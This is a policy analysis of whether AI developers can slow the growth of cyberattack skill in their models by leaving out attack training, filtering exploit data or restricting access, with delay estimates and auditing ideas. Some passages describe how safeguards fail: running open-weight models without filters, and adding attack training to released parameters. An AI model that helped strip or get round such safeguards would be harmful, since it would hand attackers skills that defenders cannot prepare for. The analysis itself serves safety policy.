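Filtering training data works fairly well against hazardous biology because a model can't easily infer missing facts. Hacking depends less on such facts, so a developer that wants to slow the growth of attack skill has to hold back something else, such as attack practice, exploit code or access to the finished model. Whether this is worth doing depends on how long the delay lasts and whom it disadvantages.

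### What a developer can hold back

A developer's simplest option is to leave attack tasks out of reinforcement learning, as Anthropic says it did for Claude Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. This takes no extra work, and the developer can add the tasks later. But the model still learns about attacks from the text it is trained on and from ordinary programming tasks.

A developer can go further and remove exploit material from the training data. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection did this for Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, built for coding and agent work. Reflection left out collections of exploits, malware source code and material on attackers' working methods. It also trained Beam to refuse harmful cyber requests.

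It is unclear how thorough the removal was. Reflection's list of pretraining filters covers duplicates, personal data and sexual content but not exploits, and the company plans to add filters for particular harms. Reflection may therefore have removed exploit material only from the later stages of training. If so, the 23.8 trillion tokens of pretraining data could still contain a lot of it.

Beam still became fairly good at attacks. On 50 capture-the-flag challenges from Irregular, it solved 9 of the 14 easy ones and about half of the 21 medium ones, but not the single expert one. It solved the second-highest number of hard challenges among the models compared. Beam beat every Western open model but trailed the leading open models, the best two of which solved 31 challenges each.

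Beam's misses on the easy challenges are surprising, because most of the other models solved all or nearly all of them. A model that does well on hard challenges but misses easy ones probably doesn't lack general ability. Beam may lack some routine attack knowledge because Reflection removed exploit material from its training, or it may have refused some of the tasks. Counting refusals and training a second copy with the exploit material left in would help distinguish between these explanations.

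The other option is to train the skill and restrict who can use it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a system that gives people more access for security work once the company has reason to trust them. The Star's *The AI wars are having a surprising cybersecurity benefit. Here’s how* (2026) reports that individuals could apply for GPT-5.5-Cyber by verifying their identity, and companies could apply through a representative. Anthropic likewise limits its Mythos models to vetted users.

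A company can change access rules faster than it can add a missing skill, which requires more training. But the rules only work while the company controls the model's parameters and its filters work. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production filters, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. Reflection couldn't rely on access rules at all, since anyone can download Beam and run it without filters.

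### Arguments about restraint

The best argument for leaving attack training out is that any delay gives defenders time to repair flaws. Suppose a hospital installs software updates every three months. If attackers get a new skill four months later than they otherwise would, the hospital has time for at least one more round of updates, and attackers can't use the flaws those updates fix. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's Logan Graham described cybersecurity as a competition between attack and defence and wanted defenders to get the new tools first.

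Time also helps developers prepare. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7 with automated cybersecurity safeguards*, Anthropic tested new cyber filters on Opus 4.7 before a broader release of models as capable as Mythos Preview. A mistake in the filters would do less harm on a model that was worse at attacks.

Sceptics reply that general progress will soon supply the missing skill. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model might reach its "High" level of cyber capability. A model at that level could, for example, write working exploits for unknown flaws in well-defended systems and use them remotely. OpenAI expected misuse to be possible with any leading developer's model (*Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, 2025). In February it predicted that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would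 soon be widely available. If that is right, leaving attack tasks out of training might delay a dangerous skill by a release or two.

Another objection is that holding back attack training hurts defenders more than attackers. OpenAI points out that attack and defence often use the same knowledge and techniques, and argues that restricting knowledge can't be the only safeguard. Most defenders use whatever model a company sells them. A hospital's IT department won't train its own, but an intelligence service could build one, steal one or train an open model further. Defenders would then face an attacker with skills they couldn't test on their own systems beforehand.

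### Estimating the delay

The earlier estimate, Δ/*g*, suits a score that rises by a fixed number of points each month. Some measures of skill grow by multiplication instead, such as the length of security task a model can complete. Suppose that this length doubles every *D* months, and that abstaining divides it by *r* at any given time. The abstaining developer then reaches each level only after general progress has multiplied its model's skill by *r*. That takes log₂(*r*) doublings, so:

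delay = *D* × log₂(*r*)

If *D* is four months and abstaining halves the skill, the delay is 4 × log₂(2) = 4 months. Other values give:

| Abstaining divides skill by | Doubling every 2 months | Every 4 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.2 months | 2.3 months | 4.7 months |
| 2 | 2 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| 4 | 4 months | 8 months | 16 months |
| 10 | 6.6 months | 13.3 months | 26.6 months |

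If skill doubles every four months, even a tenfold reduction delays its growth by little more than a year. The British institute's last estimate of the doubling time for security tasks was 4.7 months, and the models released that spring exceeded that trend. The left-hand columns may therefore describe the present better than the right-hand one.

*r* is harder to find. Training on vulnerabilities nearly doubled OpenAegis's score on CyberGym, but this doesn't mean that *r* was about 2. A percentage can't keep doubling, and the same rise might correspond to a small or large difference in the length of the tasks the model could complete. To measure *r*, someone would have to train two copies of a strong model, one with attack tasks and one without, and test both on tasks of many lengths.

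The formula also treats *r* as constant. Attack training might instead make skill grow faster, for example if developers kept adding harder attack tasks as their models improved. Suppose skill doubles every four months with such training and every five months without it. The abstaining developer takes 15 months to reach the level the other reaches in 12, and 30 months to reach the level the other reaches in 24. The delay grows from three months to six, so abstaining becomes more valuable the longer it lasts. If general ability limits attack skill, as in the by-product account, *r* is more likely to stay constant or shrink.

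### Opus 5 and the calendar

Release dates give a rough check that doesn't require a value for *r*. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and released Opus 5 on 24 July, 108 days later. Opus 5 narrowly beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but only when the test software prompted it to keep trying, and it was still well behind on Firefox.

On ExploitBench, a model that Anthropic says it kept away from cyber tasks caught up within about three and a half months of the announcement. Catching up on Firefox took longer. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released on 22 September, 168 days after announcing Mythos Preview, did at least as well as Mythos 5.1 on every cyber test in its system card. If Anthropic also kept cyber tasks out of Opus 5.5's training, the lag on Firefox was between 108 and 168 days. If skill doubles every four months, those lags would correspond to dividing skill by about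 1.9 and 2.6. But the training policy for Opus 5.5 is unknown, so only the lower figure comes from a model with a known policy.

The Firefox result is also narrower than it looks. Anthropic reported in *Section 3* (cyber) of its Mythos Preview system card that almost every successful attempt used the same two bugs. Without them, the model's rate of full exploits fell from 72.4% to 4.4%. Opus 5's shortfall may therefore reflect difficulty with a couple of particular bugs, and the lag might be very different with another set.

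These dates put a limit on how long a cheaper model without cyber training took to catch up with an earlier leading model. They don't measure how much holding back attack training delays dangerous skill, because Mythos Preview may not have been trained on attacks either.

If Mythos Preview did practise attacks, the lag is more informative, but it would probably overstate the effect of holding back attack training because Mythos Preview also seems to be the larger model. Release dates also only approximate when a model was finished, since a company may hold a finished model for weeks before announcing it, and the wait may differ between models.

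### What could undo the delay

A competitor that trains on security tasks can shorten the delay, because an attacker who can get the skill from one company doesn't have to wait for another. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came close to the first version of Mythos Preview within weeks. Le Monde Informatique's *Face à Mythos 5, OpenAI lance une version enrichie de GPT-5.5-Cyber* reports that OpenAI released the full GPT-5.5-Cyber to a restricted group in June. Opus 5 came out a month later.

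Anthropic also kept making its own strongest models better at attacks. Leaving cyber tasks out of Opus 5 therefore held back only the attack skill of a model the company planned to sell widely, which is a more modest aim, and easier to achieve, than holding back attack skill at the frontier.

Whoever holds a model's parameters can add attack training later. For a closed model, only the developer or someone who steals the parameters can do this, but anyone with suitable computers and training tasks can do it to an open model such as Beam. Reflection used about 10,500 processors for four weeks to give Beam its general skills through reinforcement learning, while Surge AI used only 64 to improve a trillion-parameter model at software work. The two runs aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that an attacker could add attack training with a small fraction of the computing power used for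 general training. It's uncertain how much this would help, since similar training helped OpenAegis a great deal and gpt-oss hardly at all.

An attacker can restore text removed from a model's training more easily than practice the model never had, because the attacker can supply the missing documents, as with the filtered biology models. Removing exploit material should therefore slow a novice more than an experienced attacker.

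General progress would close the gap even if no one added attack training, because it determines the doubling time *D*. Slowing general progress therefore also lengthens the delay from holding back attack training. If *D* rises from four months to eight, halving attack skill sets it back eight months instead of four. Anthropic has argued for slower development more broadly, and described Opus 5.5 as its first release since calling for "pacing the frontier". If dangerous skill is a by-product of general training, such a slowdown would delay it more than any choice of training tasks.

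### One developer or all of them

Suppose the leading company could train its model to a certain level of attack skill today. Without attack training, the model would have a quarter of that skill, and because *D* is four months, it would take eight months to reach the same level. With attack training, a rival one month behind would reach that level in one month, and an open-weight developer six months behind would reach it in six. Attackers can use any company's model.

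| Who abstains | Wait before attackers have the skill | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| No one | None | Leading company |
| Leading company only | 1 month | Rival |
| Leading company and rival | 6 months | Open-weight developer |
| All three | 8 months | Leading company |

In this example, one company holding back alone delays dangerous skill by a month, while an agreement between the two leading companies delays it by six. They could not delay it longer, however much skill they held back, because open-weight developers would have caught up by then. The British institute put the leading companies' lead over open-weight developers at between four and nearly seven months for cyber skill, depending on the model and the test.

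The last row is probably too optimistic. Even if the open-weight developer holds back attack training, someone else could add it to the model once the model is six months old. To get the full eight months, the developer would have to prevent that or delay releasing the parameters.

The table also leaves out access rules. If the rival offers its model only to verified defenders, attackers may have to wait much longer than a month. One company's careful vetting can therefore preserve the delay that another company creates by holding back attack training.

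No developer seems to have proposed a joint ban on attack training. The closest effort is OpenAI's work with other leading companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which OpenAI says aims at a shared understanding of threats and best practices. This could help companies agree on what to hold back, but it doesn't commit any of them to do so. Competition law might also make a ban difficult, since an agreement between rivals to make their products worse at something customers want can look like collusion.

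A search found no government statements on leaving attack tasks out of training. The US government has focused on access instead. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs, but Falls Short* reports that Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June because the Trump administration objected to foreign nationals using them. The government later lifted the restrictions. A government can more easily check whether a company is offering a model to the public than what tasks the model was trained on.

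### Checking what a company left out

Tests of a finished model can't confirm that its developer held back attack training, because general training and model size also affect the score. A model that did far better at attacks than at comparable general work would deserve investigation, but the score alone wouldn't prove that its developer had trained it on attacks.

An auditor with access to the training records could learn much more. Reflection's reinforcement learning produced over 100 million attempts at tasks. If one in a thousand involved an attack, an auditor who read 3,000 attempts chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one attack (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Software could search the rest for signs of exploits.

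An auditor would find it hard to know whether the records are complete. A company could train on attacks in a separate run, use worked examples written by another model, or add attack training after the audit. The auditor would need to trace the released parameters back through every stage of training and repeat the check for each new version. Companies would also have to show outsiders task collections that they regard as trade secrets.

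Even with complete records, the auditor would need a rule for what counts as an attack task, since ordinary bug fixing can border on security work. The auditor could fairly easily enforce a narrow rule against rewarding working exploits by looking at what each checker rewards. A ban on all practice at finding vulnerabilities would be harder to enforce and would hinder defenders more.

### What defenders lose

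Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, but exploit development is more useful to attackers. A programmer can usually fix a missing length check without writing an exploit for it, while an attacker needs a working exploit to gain anything from the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 was much closer to Mythos 5 at finding flaws than at exploiting them. If leaving cyber tasks out of training caused this pattern, it reduced the skills attackers need more than the skills defenders need.

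Defenders still use exploits. If a small team gets 300 reports of possible flaws and can repair only 20 this month, working exploits help it choose by showing which flaws are serious. Companies also pay penetration testers to break into their systems before criminals do. A model that is poor at exploits is less useful to these people and for checking whether a repair stops an attack.

A company can reduce this drawback by putting a stronger model inside a defensive product, so that customers benefit from the model without direct access to it. In May, The Star reported that Claude Security, Anthropic's tool for finding and patching flaws in a customer's own code, ran on Opus 4.7 instead of Mythos. By September, the tool used the capabilities of Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic was offering it to every Claude Enterprise customer. This doesn't help a volunteer who maintains free software and has no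 enterprise subscription, unless the company makes a separate arrangement.

When a developer holds back attack training from a model, the harm to defenders depends on what other models it offers. If that model is its only one, every defender gets less skilled help. If it also offers a stronger model to verified users, the loss falls mainly on people who can't get verified or don't know that they could. Those people often look after poorly defended systems, so they may need the help most.

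### Lighter filters for a weaker attacker

Holding back attack training can also benefit defenders, because a company can put fewer restrictions on a model that is weaker at attacks. Anthropic expected Opus 5's cyber filters to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. The filters let users look for vulnerabilities in source code but block penetration testing, exploit writing and the scanning of compiled programs whose source code isn't available.

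Some of that 85% came from a policy change that didn't depend on holding back attack training. Anthropic said Opus 5 had the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5's allowed searches for flaws in source code. Five weeks later, Anthropic allowed the same searches on Fable 5.1, although its underlying model was much better at attacks than Opus 5. Fable 5.1's filters were still more likely to intervene than Opus 5's, because Anthropic wanted a wider safety margin for a more capable model. That margin meant blocking some harmless requests.

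Weaker attack skill thus allowed a narrower safety margin, which also benefits ordinary programmers. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points out that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower than Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, although the two have identical parameters. Paddo attributes the gap to cyber filters interrupting tasks that had nothing to do with security. Some versions of Terminal-Bench include a few security tasks, so part of the loss may have been intended.

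Opus 5.5 lost some of this advantage when it caught up with the Mythos models. Its filters enforced the same policy as Opus 5's, but Anthropic widened the safety margin. According to 三村, the service passes many sensitive cyber requests to Opus 4.8. A defender without special access could get worse help from Opus 5.5 than from Opus 5 on a borderline request, because a much older model might answer it.

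Opus 4.8 serves here as a fallback, which is another use for a model that its developer kept away from attack tasks. When a filter stops a request that may be harmless, the company can pass it to a model that programs well but has little attack skill, instead of refusing it. A user with an innocent question still gets an answer, and an attacker gets less help than the stronger model could have given. This works only if the fallback model is weak at attacks, so a company that replaces it with a newer general model has to check how much attack skill the new model gained along with its better programming.
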